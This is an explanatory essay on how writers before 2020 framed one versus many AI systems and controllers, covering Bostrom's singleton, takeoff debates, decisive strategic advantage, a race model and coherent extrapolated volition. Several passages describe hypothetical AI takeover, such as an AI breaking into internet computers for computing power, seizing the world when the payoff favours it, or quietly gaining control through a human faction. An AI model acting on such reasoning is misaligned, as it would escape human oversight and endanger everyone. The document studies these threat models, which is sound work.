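# One AI or many, one controller or many: how writers before 2020 framed advanced AI, and what the 2020 stakeholder-by-system taxonomy added

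## Why the number of AI systems and of people directing them matters

Writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how many powerful actors there will be. Some expect a single government, company or machine whose decisions nobody else can overturn. They worry about whether this ruler will have good aims, since everything would depend on them. Others expect many AI systems working for many owners and competing much as firms and states do today. They worry that the competition itself could cause harm, even if nobody intends it.

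The disagreement involves two numbers: how many separately operating AI systems a scenario contains, and how many controllers, meaning independent people or institutions, direct them. These numbers are separate, since one company can run a million AI systems and a whole parliament can share one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a long study of how AI research might help humanity survive, includes a classification based on both numbers.

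### One owner and one assistant

Suppose Maria has an AI assistant that places her weekly grocery order. Kolt (2026) opens *Governing AI Agents* with a real example, OpenAI's Operator. Released in January 2025, it orders groceries, reserves restaurant tables and books flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. Maria is the principal, the person on whose behalf someone or something else acts, and the assistant is the agent. Handing over the task is delegation. Critch and Krueger prefer to describe the whole relationship between people and AI as delegation, because the word keeps humans as the ones who act and implies nothing about whether a machine has a point of view.

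The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics and law, which developed them for human agents. Economists study the losses that can arise when you hand work to someone who may know more about it than you do and may want something else. In American common law, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Kolt finds several of the problems known from human agents in AI agents too. The agent has information that the principal lacks. For example, Maria never sees the shops that the assistant passed over. The agent also has discretion, since an order to "get something for dinner" leaves nearly every choice to it. And it may not be loyal, for instance if the firm that built it takes a commission from one supermarket.

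In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two principal-agent problems, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* summarises. In the familiar one, a sponsor wants an employee to carry out their wishes. In the newer one, a developer wants the same from an AI. A sponsor can judge an employee by watching how they behave, but Bostrom held that a developer cannot rely on this with an AI. Kolt similarly doubts that incentives, monitoring and legal enforcement will work on an agent whose decisions nobody can interpret and which acts at a speed and scale no human agent can reach.

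AI researchers call the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what we want alignment. The post *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* compares it to the principal-agent problem in economics, which also concerns getting agents to try to do what we want. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose Maria's AI assistant orders apples because it believes she likes them, but she prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned by Christiano's definition, because its motive is right and it is only mistaken about a fact. Knowing more about Maria would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An assistant that knows she prefers oranges but orders apples because the apple seller pays its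 maker is misaligned, however skilful it is.

Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for software, and what a person "wants" is even harder to define. Other definitions are broader. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, seek agents that behave as their user intends, so good motives are not enough if the behaviour is wrong. Both definitions refer to a single operator or user. Critch and Krueger allow AI to be aligned with a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, and they acknowledge that alignment with many people at once is hard to define.

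### A second owner

Now Maria's husband, Tomas, starts giving the assistant orders too. There is still one AI system, but it has two controllers. The couple have $900 in a joint account. Maria tells the assistant to spend $600 on flights to visit her sister. Tomas tells it to pay a roofer a $500 deposit.

Even if the assistant understood Maria and Tomas perfectly and aimed only to serve them, it could not do everything they want, because the account does not hold enough money. Somebody has to decide how much each owner's wishes count. The assistant could follow whoever spoke first, follow whoever earns more, or take turns. These rules give different results, and choosing between them is a matter of fairness and power as much as of engineering. Some rules also change what the owners say. If the assistant pays for whatever is most urgent, Tomas has a reason to exaggerate, for example by describing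 a damp patch as a flood.

When an assistant has one owner, the difficulty is getting it to pursue that owner's wishes. A second owner adds another problem, because even an assistant that would faithfully pursue any wish it received needs a method for combining the two owners' wishes, and both owners need to accept that method.

### A second assistant

The couple give up on sharing an assistant, and each gets their own. There are now two controllers and two AI systems, and each assistant is aligned with one person. It no longer seems necessary to rank Maria's wishes against Tomas's.

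On Friday evening both assistants check the joint account and find $900. Maria's assistant books the flights for $600, and Tomas's assistant pays the roofer $500, leaving the account overdrawn by $200. Neither assistant misread an order or had a goal its owner didn't share. The overdraft happened because the account could cover either payment but not both.

The couple might tell the assistants to consult each other before spending. That would prevent the accident, but it doesn't settle who gets the money when both assistants need it. If it goes to the first to commit it, an assistant that serves Tomas well will pay the roofer on Thursday, so one that serves Maria well will book the flights on Wednesday. The assistants will keep acting earlier until the money is spent before either owner has thought the purchase over.

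The overdraft comes from having more than one system, so it could also occur if Maria lived alone and used one assistant for travel and another for house repairs. A single shared assistant would receive both orders and could avoid overdrawing the account, but the couple would again argue over which order it should follow, because two people would still be directing it.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of AI systems. Among *n* assistants there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two assistants form one pair, ten form 45, and a million form about 500 billion. Most of those pairs would never interact directly, but in a shared market all of them can affect one another through prices. Critch and Krueger cite as a real example the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices that they attribute to competing parties' automated trading systems.

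### Superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Maria and Tomas can switch their assistants off, but the early debate about one AI or many was about machines that people might not be able to switch off. The debate depended on three ideas about how such machines would arise.

Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. The worry that machines will surpass humans is older than the term. Critch and Krueger quote the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Turing wrote of machines in the plural and said they would talk with each other to sharpen their wits.

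Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at designing AI as a result, and then improves itself again. Muehlhauser and Helm trace the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to papers that the mathematician I. J. Good published between 1959 and 1970. They report that many researchers have argued that a self-improving AI could become so much more powerful than humans that we could not stop it from achieving its goals. If those goals differed from ours, the result could be disastrous.

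Takeoff is the stretch of time in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could last days or weeks (a fast takeoff) or years or decades (a slow one), and its speed affects how many powers are left at the end. Suppose two rival projects follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If ability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. These figures are only an illustration, since no real project grows at a constant rate and followers can copy or steal. But they help explain why people who expected a fast takeoff tended to picture a single winner, while people who expected a slow one tended to picture many competitors within reach of each other.

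### Where "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from

Writers on AI took the words "unipolar" and "multipolar" from the study of international relations, in which a pole is a great power. A unipolar system has one pole, a bipolar system two, and a multipolar system more than two. According to an entry on the EA Forum, some people use "multipolar" more loosely for any system with more than one. In the debate about AI, a multipolar outcome is a future in which several independent powers persist after advanced AI arrives and none can overrule the rest.

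A Hoover Institution essay describes polarity theory, from international relations, as the view that the number of actors affects the character and stability of the system more than any other variable does. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) examines one widely accepted version, that wars should become rarer and less intense as the world moves from two powers towards many. Kenneth Waltz later argued the opposite. He thought that two great powers watch each other closely and adjust quickly, whereas among many powers an important change in one can look like another country's problem. William Wohlforth has argued that a world with one great power is the most peaceful, and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has argued that the statistical link between polarity and conflict is weak. Scholars therefore had not agreed on which number is safest when writers on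 AI adopted the vocabulary.

Polarity is measured by counting states, each of them once, however many ships or computers it owns. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, similarly wrote of a "multipolar world" in which opposing agencies have significant powers, and used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. An advanced AI might itself be such an agency, or it might be one of thousands of tools that a single agency controls. A unipolar world could therefore contain millions of AI systems.

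### What the main works counted, 2004 to 2020

Some works written before 2020 already treated the number of AI systems or of people directing them as decisive, but they did not all count the same thing. Comparing what they counted helps show what Critch and Krueger's classification added.

- May 2004: Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, treated humanity as one source of guidance for one AI, which would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", as LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* entry quotes the proposal.
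- 2004: Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, counted independent decision-making powers at the top of the world order, and set a world with one such power against unchecked competition among uploads, which are human minds running on computers.
- 2005: Bostrom again counted agencies at the highest level in *What is a Singleton?*, whether the agency was a state, a machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces.
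- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* counted the projects in the race to build the first superintelligence, and the powers that would remain afterwards.
- 2016: Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* counted emulations, software that reproduces particular human brains, in a competitive economy where they do most of the work.
- January 2019: Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* counted AI services, each with a bounded task, where earlier writers had pictured one general agent.
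- March 2019: Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* described many machine-learning systems at work across society; the first of its two parts, as *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* summarises it, concerns our growing ability to "get what we can measure".
- June 2020: Critch and Krueger counted the human stakeholders who delegate and the AI systems they delegate to, and kept the two counts separate.

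## The case that one agency will come to rule

In papers from 2004 and 2005, Bostrom argued that open competition between independent powers might destroy most of what people value, and that a single ruling agency could prevent this. He also thought such an agency would probably arise sooner or later, with AI as one of several possible causes. In a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about how to make a self-improving AI safe, defended the idea that AI could lead to such an agency. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later set out the argument in more detail, in four steps, each of which critics disputed: one project's AI improves very fast, the project gains a lead that nobody can close, whoever holds the lead has a reason to use it, and the winner keeps its rivals down.

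### What a singleton is

Bostrom calls an agency a singleton if it can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. The United Nations can do neither, since it cannot tax income or overrule its strongest members. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Two singletons could share a universe, however, if they were too far apart to affect each other.

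A democratic world republic would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and so would a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine if nothing else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. A moral code could also be one, even with nobody in charge, if everyone obeyed it and it prescribed enough to make world society act towards common goals. Suppose the code tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check on each other, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread until everyone obeys it.

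According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve coordination problems on a global scale, but they need not run people's lives. A singleton could contain many different agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it.

Some readers found the idea too broad to be useful. When the researcher Carl Shulman brought up the moral code in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), a reader named Russell replied that by such a definition we already live in a singleton. We don't, because no moral code today stops states from threatening one another. But his complaint is partly fair, since we can infer little about life in that future from a prediction that covers a world republic, a dictator, a machine and a shared morality.

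### Why competition might need a ruler

Bostrom's case for wanting a singleton starts from natural selection. In the 2004 paper he attacked what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has brought us from single cells to civilisation and we can trust it to keep going in a good direction. He described two ways it might not.

In one scenario, people upload their minds and copy themselves, and engineers learn to separate a mind into modules. An upload starts buying arithmetic from a specialist firm because that is cheaper than doing it itself. Later it buys language, and eventually even decisions about its own life. Uploads that still do these things themselves are like people who grow their own vegetables, and more efficient rivals outcompete them. The result could be a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious,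 but paid work is endless drudgery that leaves no time for friendship, music or jokes.

The pressure comes from population growth. Human reproduction is slow and many people want few children, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population, and average incomes have risen. An upload can copy itself almost at once, so Bostrom thought a population of uploads might double in days or less. No economy could keep up with that, because unchecked copying is exponential, while even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed. Income per head would fall towards subsistence, and anyone who spent time or money on enjoyment would have less left for making copies.

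Bostrom wanted to protect what he called eudaemonic agents, conscious beings who still do some things for their own sake. He doubted that anyone could stop their competitors from arising without freezing society and forbidding experiment, since some people alive now would happily copy themselves and outsource everything. He preferred to change economic incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. A free market might not protect these minds unaided. The more productive agents could rob the others or capture the government, values could drift over generations, and people who all want eudaemonic beings to exist in the far future could each leave the cost to someone else.

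A single country could pass such a tax, but its economy would grow more slowly. Suppose it grows by 2% a year while an equally large neighbour without the tax grows by 3%. After a century the neighbour's economy is about 2.7 times as large, and after five centuries about 130 times. Selection would then be operating again, this time between countries, and favouring the one that cares less about enjoyment. Countries that foresaw this might drop the tax long before they fell behind. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could keep the tax indefinitely. Bostrom noted that a long war might also end in a permanent alliance with the power to enforce such rules, but that alliance would itself be a singleton, and war would be a destructive way to create one.

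In the 2005 paper, Bostrom also argued that a singleton could prevent arms races, which are expensive even when they do not end in war. It could prevent a scramble for space in which, as Hanson's model predicted, competitors burn up resources that nobody owns yet. It could also stop one state or person from using a decisive technology against everybody else. This last point is awkward for his case, because a state that did this might itself become a singleton. He answered that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

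The evolutionary argument gives a reason to want a singleton only if the bad scenarios are the default. If they are not, competition may be tolerable. Bostrom wrote that there is no strong reason to think either way.

### What Bostrom conceded about a bad one

Bostrom wrote that with a singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and those who stay can see that others live better. A bad singleton has no neighbours to provide these checks, and it could last forever if surveillance and mind control let it remove every internal challenge. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might keep a range of societies within it as insurance. He also accepted that the burden of extra bureaucracy might outweigh the gains from coordination, and that trying to create a singleton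 by force, in a world of strong opposing powers, could do great damage.

Some readers of the 2008 debate thought these concessions decisive. One of them, Chris, wrote under *Singletons Rule OK* that he preferred contending powers, even with many incidental casualties, to any singleton he could think of. He cited Lord Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt, and expected that a tyrant would eventually seize control, leaving little hope of freedom returning. A democratic singleton did not reassure him, because somebody would still have to write its constitution. Another reader answered that Acton was talking about humans and that a well-designed AI need not have human weaknesses, but admitted that it was much harder to trust the people who would set the AI up.

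Bostrom nevertheless judged it "more likely true than not" that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, a claim he called the singleton hypothesis. His main evidence was that human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to international organisations. He thought surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton to form and that cryptography might hinder it. A catastrophe could also push people towards one, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. This is weak evidence for the final step to a singleton, because both organisations left their members sovereign and a trend towards larger units could also end in a stable world of a few very large ones.

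### A fast takeoff

A technological breakthrough could bring about a singleton without any such trend, and debate about this possibility turned to AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page on the exchange, dates the main series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias to late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. "Foom" is their word for an AI suddenly becoming vastly more capable. Hanson expected AI to arrive more like the Industrial Revolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he pictured various people improving various technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention making others possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

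Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argued that progress follows a different curve once an AI can rewrite its own program. He compared this to investing $100 in a bond at 5%. If you spend the interest, you collect $250 over fifty years and still have your $100. If you reinvest it, you end up with about $1,150. Steady improvement from outside gives *y* = *mt*, where *y* is ability, *t* is time and *m* is a constant. When the rate of improvement depends on the ability already reached, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives the exponential *y* = e<sup>*mt*</sup>. Yudkowsky thought the real curve could be steeper or could flatten out, depending on whether each improvement made further ones easier. He considered it unlikely that diminishing returns would be exactly strong enough to keep an AI improving at a pace humans could follow.

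Yudkowsky gave other reasons to expect sudden jumps. In one of his examples, an AI running on a thousand processors calculates that it needs fifty years to make the changes it has planned. It then breaks into badly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would run on the larger system. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until it goes critical. He also suspected that existing computers were already fast enough for very rapid thought and that only the right program was missing. He thought the largest jump would come when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the textbook.

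Readers immediately attacked the argument from the exponential. One pointed out that *m* can take any value, so the equation describes slow growth as well as fast growth. Another reader, Phil, said that if Yudkowsky could not predict the curve in numbers, he could not rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that you can estimate the size of a keyhole without knowing the path of the object that has to pass through it. He said an AI would almost always look either stuck or explosive to a human observer, because the range in between is narrow. But he did not measure how narrow that range is, and it cannot be derived from the equation.

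Hanson's objections were about scale. In posts collected with *Total Tech Wars* (2008), he said he found it hardest to believe that an AI's abilities could double in about an hour, which was far out of line with earlier growth rates and with what most AI researchers he had talked to expected. He asked whether a single number for "smarts" could describe the abilities of very different AIs, and whether an AI's makers could slow it down near human level to check its goals. He also took seriously the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's conclusion from Eurisko, a self-improving program Lenat built in the 1980s, that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If knowledge matters more than the design of the program, an AI cannot leap ahead just by redesigning itself.

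### A lead that nobody can close

A fast takeoff produces one ruler only if it happens in one place. If the whole world economy sped up together, everyone might become more powerful without anyone dominating. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the subject treats which of these to expect as an open question. *New report*, the post announcing the paper, lists among its topics whether to expect a "local" explosion in one project or a "global" one across the economy.

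In an exchange below Hanson's post, Yudkowsky said that whether one project can take over depends on how smoothly technology improves. If the path is smooth enough, nobody wins everything, even when competitors keep their discoveries to themselves. If it is steeper, a project that refuses to share can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. If it contains cliffs, a single further discovery may let one project take over, even if everyone had shared everything until then. He put nanotechnology, the construction of things atom by atom, in the middle case and AI in the case with cliffs. Hanson replied that he had not yet seen the argument for the cliffs.

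*Superintelligence* uses the term "decisive strategic advantage", which Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), defines as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. In a fast takeoff, a lead of that length could mean an enormous gap in capability. Growth is fastest near the end, so even a rival whose own takeoff has begun might be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. The gap narrows if ideas spread or if a government seizes or regulates the leading project.

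Grace questioned how large the gap would be at the start. Grace argued that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the outside world, so the rest of the world is presumably advancing at a similar speed. A reader named Larks doubted Bostrom's claim that a rival who watched the leader closely would still need months to change its approach. Larks said that a government able to copy the leader's program could simply run it.

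In a longer reply for the same guide, Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread because a small group earns more by selling or leasing an invention than by keeping it. A project with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its effort would then be equivalent to $10 trillion, which he called a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

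Another reader, Diego Caleiro, objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can steal from it or overpower a few armies. Christiano answered that an AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it confiscate theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that very rapid change that took most of the world by surprise could give someone a decisive advantage, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump. The disagreement was therefore mostly about the speed of takeoff.

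In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a gradual takeoff does not rule out a decisive lead. He was challenging the view, by then fairly common, that no project can out-innovate everyone else combined, that other AI systems will always be only slightly weaker, and that coalitions will form against whoever is in front. He presented the post as an argument by analogy, which might be one argument among many.

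### A reason to use the lead

Yudkowsky compared payoffs to explain why an AI able to take over the world might want to. If an AI that does not care about people is the only one with advanced nanotechnology, and it values sharing and trading at 10 and taking over the universe at 1,000, it takes over. He stressed in *Singletons Rule OK* that this argument assumes an AI without humane goals and no binding agreement already in force. Other possible minds might have the same option and leave everyone alone.

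Yudkowsky also thought that well-meaning people had a reason to want some kind of central authority. He wrote that a world of many powers able to attack one another would waste its resources on defence, and that nobody could prevent a sadist from tormenting vast numbers of captive minds in private. Russell replied that a hundred concerned neighbours could point lasers at the sadist, and Yudkowsky asked how they would know what he was doing. If AI turned out not to allow a sudden takeover, Yudkowsky's fallback was a constitution for uploads that gave ultimate control to a majority.

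Hanson worried that projects announcing a plan to take over the world could provoke serious conflict, even if their AI could never do it. He argued that any new technology can look like a war if you assume the other side wants total victory, and that a total war exists once a substantial group believes it does. He preferred to treat AI as an industry in which firms seek profits under a system of property and come to depend on each other. Yudkowsky protested that he had not threatened anybody, and that whether a winner could take everything was a factual question about technology. Hanson conceded that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition.

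A group able to take over the world might not choose to. The United States had the only atomic bombs for several years after 1945 and did not use them to rule the world. It instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear technology, but the Soviet Union refused. Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, based on Bostrom's chapter, attributes American restraint to "quintessentially human considerations" that might not hold back an AI. According to Grace's summary of the book, Bostrom thought a superintelligence more likely than a human group to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton. Larks gave a possible reason. A government might refuse a gamble with even odds of world domination or destruction, while an AI without that aversion to risk might accept it.

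Other readers doubted that the bomb had given the United States a decisive advantage. One of them, Lumifer, pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have crippled it. If so, we can infer less about American motives from the country's restraint, because it may never have had a decisive advantage to use.

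### Keeping rivals down

An agency with a decisive lead would still have to stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought it could do this with its superior technology, especially in the fields that mattered most for its security, but he did not explain in detail how.

Readers of Grace's guide looked for precedents. Joshua Fox proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in each of which a few hundred men defeated a state of millions. Others replied that the Spaniards took rulers hostage, brought diseases that did much of the damage, and had many local rebels on their side. Kokotajlo added years later that an AI could find allies too. He said its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which took the AI's advice and found at the end that the AI was in charge.

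One reader, SteveG, thought it nearly impossible to suppress every rival AI, because one could hide for thousands of years or flee at nearly the speed of light. Sebastian Hagen answered that a ruling AI need not be the only one. It would only have to watch the others and limit their power, for instance by controlling how much computing each received. This fits Bostrom's definition, which requires supremacy but allows any number of weaker agents. Hagen's answer does not cover a rival that has already escaped the ruler's reach.

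### A mathematical model of the race

Believing that the winner takes everything may affect how carefully competitors build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models this and examines how the number of competitors affects the chance of disaster during the race. The model assumes that the first AI will be very powerful, so it gives no evidence that a race must produce a single ruler.

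Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from the range 0 to *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

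Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They considered three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's.

When no team has any information, all teams choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But it also loses *ε*/*n*, because it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n* and its AI is now riskier by *ε*. Gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. If *µ* is smaller, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level they choose.

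The calculation changes when the teams can see each other. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.9. The weaker team can beat that only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would make a win worth just under 0.3. Letting the stronger team win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the weaker team has no reason to undercut it. If the stronger team were any more careful, the weaker team would gain by undercutting it. The stronger team therefore sets its safety at the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example the chance of disaster is 40%, and it would be 70% if enmity were 1.

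Averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster for *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the danger is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on the model's other parameters. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as *µ* grows. A team that also knows its rivals' capabilities takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which remains more common.

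Adding teams never reduces the chance of disaster when teams know no one's capability or everyone's. When each team knows only its own, adding teams can raise or lower that chance. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 56% to 72%. With the same enmity and *µ* = 4, it falls slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because at least one of five teams is likely to be strong enough to win without taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues still recommended encouraging teams to merge, and thought splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. They also recommended building trust between teams, since lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of the model.

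They acknowledged that real teams would have uncertain information and would not all dislike each other equally. Readers discussing the paper on LessWrong in 2017 had other doubts. In *AI arms race*, one of them argued that an AI needs some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all. For those kinds, the score *c* − *s* is misleading, because a team that skimped on them would fall behind. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator. The model has none, so nothing in it can punish a team for cutting corners before the disaster happens.

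## Coherent extrapolated volition and humanity as one principal

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, teams take risks partly because they dislike the prospect of a rival's success. They would have less reason to dislike it if every team planned to give its AI the same goal, one that took account of everyone's wishes. Yudkowsky proposed such a goal in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He intended it for an AI powerful enough to act as a singleton. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

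### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky's essay begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would choose if they knew more and had improved in certain other ways.

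One improvement is thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. With another week's thought, Fred might see a simpler way to get what he wants. Another improvement is becoming "more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that his real reason is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The AI also should not predict what each person would become in isolation, because people change partly by living with one another.

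Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would use a detailed model of each person's mind to estimate what that person would think after gaining new knowledge, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty years. He called the procedure a "dynamic" and did not say how to program it.

He used three terms, which he called ad hoc, for the ways such a prediction can be unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when nobody can tell whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if he didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

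Yudkowsky thought that people helping their friends should go only a little beyond what those friends say they want, because we predict badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should not believe a politician who claims to be carrying out that person's deeper wishes. Coherent extrapolated volition would let an AI go further, so the proposal depends heavily on the AI predicting much better than we do.

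### Where wishes agree and where they do not

Yudkowsky used "coherence" to mean strong agreement among many extrapolated people whose wishes are clear and predictable, without strong opposition from others. The AI would consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

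The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Where people's future choices could go several ways, the AI should leave the options open. If the whole calculation becomes too chaotic, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky later explained that "coherent" means the AI should act on the parts of what people want that fit together, which need not be everything they want. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later defence of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone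 would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people would go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone.

Yudkowsky expected extrapolated people to agree more than living people do, partly because more knowledge would correct the factual mistakes behind some disagreements. He also expected hatreds to tend to cancel out, since each side in a conflict hates the other. The wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, would add up instead. If agreement still failed to appear, he would let the AI try a few other reasonable definitions of what humanity "wants", but not search through every possible definition until one gave an answer, so the result might be that humanity wants nothing in this sense.

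Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a description of a good world to live in with one of the "initial dynamic", the program that runs first and works out what should replace it. The replacement might be another AI, a constitution or a legislature. He now worried that if the initial dynamic needed too much agreement before acting, people could never replace the programmers' first attempt. So the essay leaves the required level of agreement open.

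### Removing the reason to fight

Yudkowsky thought that programmers who wrote their own moral principles into a superintelligence would get some of them wrong and be unable to correct the mistakes later. People once accepted slavery as normal, and something we accept now may horrify our descendants just as much. He also thought that programmers don't deserve more say than anyone else. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he gave libertarianism, socialism and making people happy as examples of goals that programmers should not build in, even if they think those goals are good.

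Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who could build a superintelligence and were careful enough to fear their own errors. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew with the same task. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an, so the programmers need advice that he could accept and would also want them to follow. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to extrapolate his own wishes and to include the whole world, because they could not persuade him to include only Islam.

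Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, explained why ideological opponents might both accept CEV. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist would both dislike a compromise that let girls attend school only up to ninth grade. But each is sure of being right, so each can expect their own view to prevail once people know more and think more clearly. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it, though it notes that such agreement is easier before anyone has seen the result.

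The argument does not work on someone who wants to own the world. Yudkowsky called this person Dennis and replied that nobody else has a reason to give Dennis what he wants. He then set aside projects run by a Dennis and those too reckless to worry about their own mistakes, and asked whether the rest would have anything to fight over. He said he did not know. CEV might therefore help cautious people who already want to avoid a conflict, but it gives Dennis no reason to stop racing.

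### Billions of people, one set of instructions
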